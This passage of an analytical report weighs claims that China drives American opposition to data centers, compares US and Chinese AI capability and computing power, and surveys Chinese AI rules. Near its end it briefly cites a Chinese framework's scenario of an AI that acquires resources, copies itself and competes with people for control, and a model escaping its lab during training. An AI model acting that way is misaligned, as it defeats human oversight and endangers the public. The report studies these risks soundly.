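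The Chinese government also has advisers with very different priorities. Gao Wen calls development "paramount", while Yao and Zeng have warned for years that it could end in disaster. It is therefore impossible to tell from an advisory post alone which view a Chinese scientist holds, or which one the government will follow.

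## Chinese propaganda in American arguments over data centers and AI

The best-documented case of covert Chinese propaganda about American AI is a small campaign about electricity bills. OpenAI exposed it in June 2026, when it announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts whose users were probably in China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the accounts' posts, which few people noticed.

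### The accounts OpenAI banned

The people behind the first group wrote instructions in Chinese asking for short comments and images in English, which they posted on X while posing as Americans. They argued that data centers use so much power that households pay more for electricity. One comic strip drew on a regional newspaper's report about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. They also linked to genuine news stories and used the hashtag #datacentersuccess, even though the campaign opposed data centers.

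OpenAI thinks these people worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. No other public evidence ties posts against data centers more closely to the Chinese state. But OpenAI does not say whether a client asked for those posts, and they may have been the company's own idea. The same team also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, which a provincial government would have a more obvious reason to pay for. Even an order from a province would not show that leaders in Beijing planned to slow American AI.

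The second group dealt mainly with trade. Its users asked ChatGPT for comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs as an attempt to dominate technology, and told it to draw President Trump but leave out Xi Jinping. Some other requests resembled police work, such as assessments of the risk from protests. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI could not tell which institution the users worked for. It also linked the group to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

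Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no response. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far their messages spread. It did not publish the number of accounts in either group. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, said the operators were interfering in a debate that "existed already", according to *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR story published by Michigan Public.

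OpenAI's finding that the campaign had almost no effect is fairly credible. As CyberScoop points out, OpenAI is not neutral, because it has sought to raise large sums to build data centers. But that interest would have given it more reason to exaggerate the campaign's reach than to play it down.

OpenAI still considers the campaign important as a sign of what Chinese operators want. It compares the false claims about ChatGPT to a 2022 campaign in which fake accounts attacked Lynas, a company planning to process rare earths in Texas. China dominates that industry, and researchers concluded that the 2022 campaign was meant to damage a competitor. The earlier campaign makes it more plausible that someone in China would also try to damage American AI companies.

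X found a similar campaign in August. Its safety team identified 200,000 accounts suspected of belonging to Chinese influence operations, and about 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had posted about American AI and energy policy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). The posts complained about strain on the grid and higher utility prices, and some included cartoons of data center operators getting rich at the public's expense, according to Slashdot's *Is China Secretly Fueling America's Data Center Rage?*. The small share suggests that the subject was not a priority for whoever ran the accounts, though X may have missed some accounts.

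### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's three channels

The Bitcoin Policy Institute makes a much larger accusation. Sam Lyman's first report, in May 2026, blamed state media, Neville Roy Singham's nonprofits and European billionaires. A second report, in June, covered local campaigns against data centers. Before joining the Treasury, Lyman worked for Riot Platforms, a digital asset and AI infrastructure company.

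The evidence from Chinese state media consists of a handful of stories. In October 2025, the broadcaster CGTN blamed "energy-hungry data centers" for rising power prices in several parts of the United States. China Daily ran an article in March 2026 headlined "AI boom sends electricity bills in US skyrocketing". In April, Global Times wrote that American data centers faced a "difficult birth", partly because they depend on electrical equipment from China.

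Lyman argues that "the asymmetry is what gives the operation away", because the Chinese government pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centers while its media complain about American ones. But a government can subsidize its own industry and welcome a rival's problems without running an operation. The Chinese outlets also publish under their own names. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* says American news organizations have covered the same protests and rising bills countless times. Samm Sacks told Capelouto that Chinese state media was probably "riding that wave" rather than starting it.

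Singham's network is the most serious part of the case. Singham, an American who lives in Shanghai, sold his software company, Thoughtworks, in 2017 for a reported $785 million. He is married to Jodie Evans, a co-founder of the anti-war group CodePink, and his organizations have supplied about a quarter of the group's budget. A 2023 New York Times investigation, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), found that he "works closely with the Chinese government media machine". Singham says he does not work at the Chinese Communist Party's direction.

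The table lists the main figures that the Bitcoin Policy Institute has collected from its own research and other groups' reports.

| Figure | What it counts | Connection to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| $278 million | Payments from Singham's organizations to six American nonprofits, 2017–2023 | The donor cooperates with Chinese state media, but the figure does not trace the money to the Chinese government |
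| $23.6 billion | Five projects that stalled or moved after campaigns involving a socialist party | Indirect at most, through the party's ties to Singham |
| Over $2 billion | Grants from six charities with foreign ties to American advocacy groups | The largest named donors are Swiss and British |
| Over $39 million | Foreign donations to 12 groups that oppose data centers | The donors are mainly Swiss, British and Danish |

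Singham's proceeds from selling Thoughtworks could have covered the $278 million more than twice, so he could have made the payments without a secret Chinese subsidy. The payments also funded everything the six nonprofits did, and the figure ends in 2023, about two years before the local campaigns in Lyman's second report.

Much of what Singham's network has published about AI would not slow American development. Tricontinental, a think tank he funds, has argued against American chip restrictions since 2021. Lifting them could help China develop AI faster, but it would not force American labs to slow down. CodePink comes closer to fitting Lyman's accusation, because in January 2026 it published an article against American data centers that also condemned "the new Cold War on China".

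Lyman's strongest-sounding evidence of Chinese money is a charge sheet that the Delhi police filed in 2024 in a case against NewsClick, a news site connected to Singham. The police called the Chinese government the network's "ultimate paymaster". Lyman writes that the payments were "judicially identified" as coming from the Chinese government, but a charge sheet contains police allegations, which a court has yet to test.

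The $23.6 billion comes from the second report, which describes 21 campaigns in 14 states by the Party for Socialism and Liberation. Lyman treats the party as part of Singham's network. Attributing the stalled projects to Beijing would require showing that Beijing directs Singham, Singham directs the party, and the party stopped the projects.

Even the party's role in stopping these projects varied a lot. About half of the $23.6 billion comes from a $12 billion campus in DeForest, Wisconsin, where residents had formed their own group and the party supported them. In Franklin Township, Indiana, a residents' group led the opposition to a $1 billion Google project. A $3.6 billion project in Tucson moved to land outside the city after the council rejected it. The party played a larger role in Prince George's County, Maryland, where its local chapter taught residents to canvass and collected over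 20,000 signatures against a $5 billion project. The county then paused permits for data centers.

The European money is even weaker evidence against Beijing. Charities founded by the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss have given American nonprofits about $700 million, including about $278 million to one group, the Sixteen Thirty Fund. The Oak Foundation, founded by the British billionaire Alan Parker, has given over $750 million. These grants covered many causes, particularly the environment. The more relevant figure is the $39 million that went to groups opposing data centers, though those groups also work on other issues.

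Lyman links the Oak Foundation to China by citing its grants to reduce the environmental damage from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building infrastructure abroad. One recipient is based in Beijing and works with the government. The grants went from a European foundation to work in or about China, so they are not evidence that China paid for anything in America.

Lyman also points out that Senator Sanders introduced his data center bill 107 days after more than 230 organizations signed a letter demanding a moratorium. Lyman thinks such speed is typical of coordinated advocacy. It may well be, but organizations write joint letters to coordinate their demands, and they don't need a foreign sponsor to do so.

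### How the accusation reached Congress

Republicans were making the accusation before Lyman's first report. In March 2026 Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, told an industry conference that China would use America's free press to stop Americans from building data centers. In April the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, published an article on Chinese, Russian and Iranian coverage. Lyman used the same Chinese stories, according to Domino Theory.

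Nathan Leamer wrote in the Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (1 May 2026) that a moratorium "does not pause AI. It pauses American AI." He is right that Sanders's bill would not stop anyone from building data centers in China. That supports the claim that a moratorium would benefit China, but not the claim that Beijing is behind the opposition. Leamer also mentions 142 activist groups in 24 states, and a few Chinese news stories seem unlikely to have persuaded that many people.

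Leamer runs Build American AI, the group that paid influencers to warn about China and has links to executives at OpenAI and Palantir. In the WIRED investigation that Domino Theory quotes, Taylor Lorenz wrote that many viewers probably did not realize the message came from corporate interests. By paying influencers, Leamer's group was trying to sway the public in much the way he accused Beijing of doing, though that does not make his argument wrong.

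On 4 June Guthrie and two other Republicans wrote to the FBI and the White House about evidence that "strongly suggests" foreign influence campaigns against American AI. They wanted a briefing by 18 June, according to Gizmodo. According to TechRadar, their evidence came from the Bitcoin Policy Institute and Power The Future, a group that promotes fossil fuels.

Six days later Senator Cotton (2026) asked the Justice Department to investigate. His letter claims more than the evidence in Lyman's report supports. Cotton describes a network of foreign actors "led by the Chinese Communist Party" and then mentions the $2 billion in foreign charitable money, without saying that much of it comes from Swiss and British donors. He also writes that "various investigations" have found China to be the ultimate paymaster of Singham's network. In Lyman's report, the paymaster description comes from the Delhi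 police.

Six House Republicans sent the Justice Department another letter on 21 July, citing both of Lyman's reports and OpenAI (Office of Representative Gooden, 2026). OpenAI's findings were independent of Lyman's work, but they concerned a campaign that had failed. Otherwise, politicians mostly repeated the same evidence from one letter to the next.

By then federal prosecutors were investigating Singham. *Congress backs Justice Dept. probe into alleged financial crimes of Shanghai-based businessman* (2026) reported on 2 July that a grand jury was looking into possible wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering. According to the CBS News report *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated* (Lynch and Jacobs, 2026), the inquiry began with possible violations of the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government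 to register. Prosecutors later began examining whether Singham had moved money unlawfully through his nonprofits and lied on their tax forms.

A foreign-agent case could produce the evidence that the orchestration claim lacks, because prosecutors would need to show that Singham or his groups acted for a foreign principal. A tax fraud conviction would do little to support the claim. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department appears to have published a finding that Beijing directed or paid for opposition to data centers. The Heritage Foundation's *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, published in late August or later, cites the House Republicans' inquiries, which are only requests for evidence.

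President Ronald Reagan made a similar accusation in 1982 against the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. He said foreign agents had helped start the movement and keep it going. The FBI concluded, in a report made public in March 1983, that the Soviet Union had tried to influence the movement but did not control it. Soviet efforts did not explain why so many Americans had joined. The freeze would have applied to both countries, but Sanders's data center bill would apply only to the United States, so a foreign rival would have more to gain from the bill.

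### Independent checks

Researchers who track foreign propaganda have found little of it in the data center debate. Darren Linvill, who co-leads Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, told NPR that "we haven't found much" and that Chinese state media seems much more interested in promoting China's data centers than in attacking America's. He could not rule out secret payments to influencers or activists, but he thought China had no need to make them because real people already felt strongly about the issue.

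Graphika, a company that analyzes social media, had followed opposition to data centers for a year on Facebook, Bluesky, TikTok and other platforms. It told WIRED that Americans were leading the conversation and that it had not seen organized or large-scale foreign campaigns, with two exceptions. One was a network of accounts with AI-generated faces that occasionally mentioned American technology companies. The other was a set of Facebook pages with AI-generated pictures. People in Bangladesh ran many of these pages, perhaps just to make money.

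The industry's examples look more like Graphika's second exception than a Chinese operation. Pro-AI groups said in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* that China and its proxies were behind a wave of hostile posts, but admitted that they could not say how many. The accounts in their sample were based in South Asia, Africa and Poland, and included a Bangladeshi Facebook page called "Indiana Life" with 44,000 followers. A Chinese operator could hide behind accounts in other countries, but the groups offered no evidence that one had, and a page owner in Bangladesh can earn money from posts that anger Americans without Beijing's help.

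The most specific accusation came from Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor who wanted to build a Utah data center campus about twice the size of Manhattan. O'Leary said his team had examined internet addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government. He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that helps Democratic candidates. Both denied the accusation, and O'Leary did not respond when NPR asked about his claims.

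NPR checked the nonprofit's tax filings because one of its staff members said O'Leary had claimed that China was sending millions of dollars. The filings show revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in earlier years. They cannot rule out a payment in 2026, when the fight over the campus took place, but O'Leary, who made the accusation, has not published the evidence he said he had.

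Opposition to data centers is also far too widespread for the known Chinese campaigns to explain. In a Gallup poll from March 2026, 71% of Americans said they would oppose an AI data center in their area, 48% of them strongly. Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, so people there know from experience what it is like to live near one. Their support for building new ones fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in April 2026.

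A small campaign could still tip a close decision, but several of the votes that Lyman lists as successes for the socialist party were unanimous, including 7–0 decisions in Tucson and Chandler, Arizona, and an 11–0 vote in Charlotte, North Carolina. In Monterey Park, California, about 86% of voters approved a permanent ban. The party can fairly claim to have brought people to meetings, but it won fewer than 170,000 votes nationwide in the 2024 presidential election.

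Some people who worry about China dislike the accusation too. Ryan Fedasiuk, of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, wrote that it was "not a winning political message" to tell Americans that the Communist Party had paid for their opinions.

### Electricity bills are not AI safety

Nearly all the evidence of Chinese propaganda concerns trade, chip restrictions or the cost of data centers. OpenAI's report describes no posts about loss of control, a pause or safety talks. Going by the published descriptions, the posts that X found were about the grid, utility prices and greedy companies. The state-media stories against data centers that Lyman and Leamer cite are about power and equipment. For AI safety, Lyman relies on the Sanders panel and its two Chinese speakers' appearances in state media, which are weak evidence of a campaign.

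Critics often combine the debate over AI's dangers with the one over electricity. Leamer attacks "AI doomers", people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, in the title of an article, but the article's examples of Chinese propaganda are about electricity. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate*, writes that OpenAI's findings make Sanders's efforts look "even more reprehensible", and criticizes the senator for inviting the Chinese scientists. Yet those scientists had come to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, while the fake accounts were complaining about power prices. Rosen also accepts that the campaign seems to have had little effect.

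Sanders's critics have some reason to connect data centers with AI safety, since he has proposed both a moratorium on data centers and a ban on superintelligence. In a Wall Street Journal article, he also listed environmental damage alongside the risk to human survival. Someone who wants to slow AI for safety reasons may welcome a moratorium that passed because of concern about electricity bills. If Chinese propaganda helped pass such a moratorium, the propaganda would also serve that person's goal, but that would not mean Beijing had inspired the concern about safety.

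Beijing also has a reason to prefer complaints about American power bills to warnings that AI could escape human control, because those warnings apply just as much to Chinese labs. Covert accounts that promoted an American pause without mentioning China's own development would be much better evidence for the orchestration claim than anything OpenAI or X has published.

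## How fast China is pushing its own AI

Hawks also judge Chinese officials' warnings about AI by what China does at home. If China is developing AI as fast as possible, hawks have some reason to doubt the warnings. How much reason depends on the kind of AI, because safety advocates worry most about frontier models. A country can use ordinary AI throughout its factories without trying to build a frontier model.

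### The "AI+" plan and the army

China's main AI policy is mostly about using AI. The State Council published it in August 2025 as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually called the "AI+" plan. Its target "penetration rate" for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) is over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030.

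The plan's percentages count devices and agents, not companies, and the devices include cars, phones, home appliances and wearables. Alvin Wang Graylin seems to have misread them when he told Lindsay that China wants AI in 70% of its industry, and eventually in essentially every company. The State Council did not explain what the 70% is a share of. China might get much of the way to 70% by selling people new phones, which would be little evidence of how advanced its frontier models are.

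An opinion article in the South China Morning Post notes that the plan stops short of pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. But the plan also calls for better basic models, breakthroughs in AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, all of which would help a lab that wanted to build AGI.

Local governments have made Chinese chips cheaper to run. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centers, but only if they used domestic chips. Chinese chips need more electricity than Nvidia's to do the same work, so part of the subsidy offsets that disadvantage.

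The PLA has its own program to build AI into weapons, intelligence work and command, which it calls "intelligentization" (智能化). Xi told the Communist Party's congress in 2022 to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assessed the results in a 2026 report that appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). The report found that leading Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that high energy use and slow responses had prevented wide deployment. The American military is pursuing the same uses, so the PLA's program is weak evidence of what Beijing thinks about losing control of AI.

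### How many months behind

McGuire does not explain how he arrived at an eight-month American lead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, published the same figure shortly before the May summit, so the two may be a single estimate. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier.

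CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. On its scale, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. CAISI then drew trend lines through the best American and the best Chinese models and compared when each country reached a given level. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

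An eight-month gap means a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, where every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If the Chinese model had an even chance of solving a task, the American one would solve it more than nine times out of ten.

DeepSeek's own test results put its model only about two months behind. Much of the difference from CAISI's estimate comes from the choice of tests. On one set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train a model on published questions, sometimes by accident, so unpublished tests are usually more trustworthy. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls,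 but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark scores into a similar index. Epoch found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States. Other estimates compare open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so these comparisons are a rough guide to the gap between the countries. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (UK AISI, 2026) cover only skill in cyberattacks.

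| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | American and Chinese models in five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Closed and open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Barry | Closed and open models on cyber tasks | 6–7 months |
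| UK AISI, July 2026 | Closed and open models on cyber tasks | 4–7 months |

The British institute estimated the gap in cyber skills at six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap has since narrowed, though the institute thinks it has roughly held steady since July. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October, did about as well on three new tests as a Claude model from June.

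Part of the disagreement comes from how analysts convert scores into months. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, companies release models at intervals, and a Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an American one. If a Chinese model released in October scores between American models from January and April, an analyst could call the gap nine months or six. Fitting trend lines, as CAISI does, avoids this choice.

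Raw test scores can make the same gap between Chinese and American models look very large or very small. In July, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2% for cyber skills, while top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Three months earlier, Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford finding that the two countries' top models were only 2.7% apart. Models improve quickly on hard new tasks but hardly at all on tasks they have nearly mastered, so a gap of several months could produce both results.

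Most of this evidence fits an American lead of four to eight months. But these comparisons mostly cover released models, and American labs have stronger unreleased ones, so the true lead may be longer.

### How much computing power

McGuire also estimates that China will produce about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. He does not show his calculation, but analysts usually multiply the number of chips each side will produce by how many calculations a chip can do per second. The result depends heavily on how many working chips Huawei and other Chinese companies can make, which outsiders have to guess.

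A production figure also leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that China had about 15% of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters, and the United States about 75%. China's share was therefore about 20% of the American share, ten times McGuire's percentage. The estimate is old and covers only the clusters that researchers could identify, but it shows why a country's chip production can be a poor guide to its computing power.

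SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, says restricted Nvidia chips that together use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). For scale, Graylin says a gigawatt of data centers now costs $45 billion to $50 billion to build.

Chinese labs are still short of computing power. In July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to Kimi K3 because it could not keep up with demand, as Shen reports in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (2026). But Graylin doubts that chip restrictions can hold China back for long. He cites a Chinese food delivery company that trained a large model entirely on about 50,000 Huawei chips and came within a few months of the best American models.

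### Smuggling and copying

Some of the chips reached China illegally. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which Chinese companies are not allowed to buy, and of using more of them in Thailand. He also said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, switching between access methods to avoid detection. Stan reports in *White House* (2026) that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

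Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, told Congress in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that Anthropic had traced over 16 million distillation exchanges with its models to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to the Chinese company MiniMax. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

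Mahmood also mentions Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets, after he took more than two thousand pages about Google's AI technology.

Mahmood thinks distillation may explain why Chinese models stay a few months behind American ones, because independent research would be unlikely to produce such a steady gap. But the gap Epoch AI found ranged from four to 14 months, which is not very steady. Chinese labs could also follow closely by reading published research and hiring good people. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

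Hawks often cite this copying as proof that China is racing, but Chinese labs that depend on new American models would also slow down if American labs paused.

### The November rule on rented chips

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November restrictions on rented computing power, according to the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS 2026). Bessent's Treasury was therefore tightening the chip controls while he negotiated with Beijing on safety.

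Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" across one data center or several linked ones. An Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, provides about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. That is a small number for a lab training a large model, compared with the food delivery company's 50,000 Huawei chips.

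The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centers that already rent this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license. Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the customer is American. Morrison Foerster thinks the government's claims in the rule about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal are open to dispute. Some of what Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing in Thailand may therefore have been legal under a loophole.

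Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release brought the same improvement as before, its models would improve at half the current rate or less. Zhipu AI (Z.AI) did not release GLM-5.5 in November as planned. One source blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027.

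The labs may find ways around the rule. SemiAnalysis expects them to train models in China and run them for customers in overseas data centers. Zhipu has also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size.

### Is China racing toward superintelligence?

Mahmood sees the theft and smuggling as part of a state-backed drive to overtake the United States by 2030. McGuire thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists using dangerous models, and says this is why it tries to steal American technology.

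Graylin thinks this misreads what China wants. He argues that two countries are in a race only if they have the same goal, and he thinks only one or two Chinese labs share the American preoccupation with AGI. The government paid little attention to DeepSeek until the company's models became famous in January 2025. Graylin says it initially scolded the founder for giving such a good model away.

Graylin's main evidence is China's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200. He thinks the chip is about twice as good as Huawei's, so a government trying to reach AGI as fast as possible would have wanted it. He also says China spends $50 billion to $80 billion a year on AI, while the United States spends over $1 trillion.

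Passing up the H200 does suggest that Beijing will accept some delay for the sake of independence. But a government preparing for a long race might make the same choice, and Chinese labs were renting better chips abroad in the meantime. Graylin also seems to undercount the ambitious labs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025 and called superintelligence the ultimate goal.

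Graylin is probably closer to the truth about the Chinese government, whose "AI+" plan is mainly about adopting AI. The hawks are probably closer to the truth about some of the companies, since several Chinese labs are clearly trying to catch up with the most advanced American AI, sometimes by breaking American rules. The government could still adopt the labs' goal if it came to believe that AGI was near.

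Chinese warnings about AI could be true even if China were racing all-out to build it. Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu, signed the 2024 statement on red lines, and his company is trying to build a model with about 3 trillion parameters. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed a warning about human extinction from AI in 2023, and their companies have released more capable models since. Anyone who dismisses Zhang's warning because of his company's speed would have to dismiss theirs too.

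Governments can be just as inconsistent. Bessent suggested talks about AI agents that nobody can control, while Trump refused to slow American labs down. A government that fears AI may even speed up if it thinks the worst outcome is a rival building the most powerful systems first. The speed of Chinese companies is therefore a weaker test of Beijing's sincerity than whether it has ever held them back for safety.

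## The rules China imposes on AI at home

Beijing has held its technology companies back before. Between 2020 and 2022 it suspended the stock market launch of the payments company Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and ruined much of the private tutoring industry (Singer and Sheehan 2025, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*). The Communist Party did this to reassert its power over companies that had grown rich and influential, not because their AI was dangerous.

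AI safety advocates can point to China's newer rules on AI itself as evidence that an American slowdown might not leave China racing ahead alone. A Chinese company, for example, cannot legally open a chatbot to the public until the government has reviewed it. But the rules support that argument only if they slow the development of frontier models, and most of them deal with what AI tells people.

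### Getting approval for a chatbot

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, released very strict draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. The draft would have required companies to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of everything their models learned from or produced, a standard that Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. Chinese scholars published objections, and Baidu quietly lobbied for changes. The CAC softened the text and issued it that July as the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services.

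The measures cover services that companies offer to the public in China. They do not apply to a model that a lab trains and uses only internally, however capable it is.

Before launching a chatbot, a company has to assess its security and file the results with the CAC. A government standards committee, TC260, set out the tests in February 2024. In outline, the company must:

1. check a sample from each source of training data, and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful
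2. write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks
3. put at least 1,000 of those questions to the model, which must answer at least 90% of them acceptably
4. show that the model refuses at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones
5. submit the results and wait for the CAC to register the service

The permitted questions include some about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics. The chatbot has to answer these questions in a way the authorities find acceptable.

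Eight of the 31 risks concern "core socialist values" and include inciting people to overthrow the state and damaging the country's image. Most of the others concern discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights. No pass rate depends on whether a model could evade its operators or help someone design a pathogen. A similar national standard took effect in November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but a company that ignored it would struggle to register a chatbot.

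The penalties come mostly from other laws, such as those on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't apply, regulators can warn a company, criticize it publicly or order it to fix the problem, and in serious cases they can suspend the service. The CAC dropped a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) from the draft. The revised Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, addresses AI security for the first time (Li 2026, *AI Era Unleashes New Cybersecurity Imperatives*) and sets fines of up to 10 million yuan. Having to take its chatbot offline would hurt Alibaba more than a fine of that size, which it could easily afford.

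The CAC registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to Singer and Sheehan, and its running total had passed 600 by November 2025. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure that puts the number of Chinese large language models at nearly 1,000, but some models never become public services.

Companies seem to comply. Baidu released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, by invitation only in March 2023 and opened it to everyone at the end of August, about two weeks after the measures took effect. The CAC also audits chatbots, focusing heavily on how they answer politically sensitive questions. In June 2025 it announced that a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 products. But the CAC publishes lists of registered services without their test results, so outsiders cannot check whether a chatbot met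 the pass rates.

The approval system can therefore delay a product, as it probably did with Ernie Bot, but it did not stop Baidu from improving the model in the meantime.

Registrations may have sped up because officials worry less about chatbots than they once did. Singer and Sheehan suggest one reason is that a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a slip about Taiwan or the Tiananmen protests threatens the Party less than a social media post that millions share.

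### Labels and artificial companions

Some later rules aim at least partly to protect the public from deception and emotional harm. Since September 2025, companies have had to mark AI-generated content with a visible label and a hidden tag in the file. The tags can also help the authorities trace where a video came from, so the rule serves the Party as well as viewers.

The rules on human-like companion services are harder to explain as political control. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that the agencies narrowed several provisions of their December draft but strengthened protections for children. Companies may not offer virtual romantic partners to minors.

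Sheehan describes how regulators first built their system of registration and testing to control information, and then used the same tools for labels, AI companions and, increasingly, AI agents. They could presumably use these tools for dangerous capabilities too. The CAC already makes companies test a chatbot before launch, so it could add questions about pathogens or cyberattacks. But a test before launch would come too late if a model escaped from the lab during training.

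### Guidance on catastrophic risk

China's main binding rules on AI deal mostly with content, consumers and social order. Its main measures on catastrophic risk are guidance or voluntary promises.

| Measure | Main concern | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of public chatbots (2023) | Political content, discrimination, personal rights | Yes |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Deception and disinformation | Yes |
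| Companion services (2026) | Children and emotional dependence | Yes |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | A wide range of risks, including loss of control | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines | Catastrophic risk | No |
| Chinese industry pledge | Safety practices inside companies | No |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Catastrophic risk | No |

TC260, the committee behind the chatbot tests, also writes the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 said in the first version, published in September 2024, that nobody could rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That version also covered the use of AI to make chemical,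 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes, along with the Party's usual concern about online content. The CAC raised the biological danger again in early September 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

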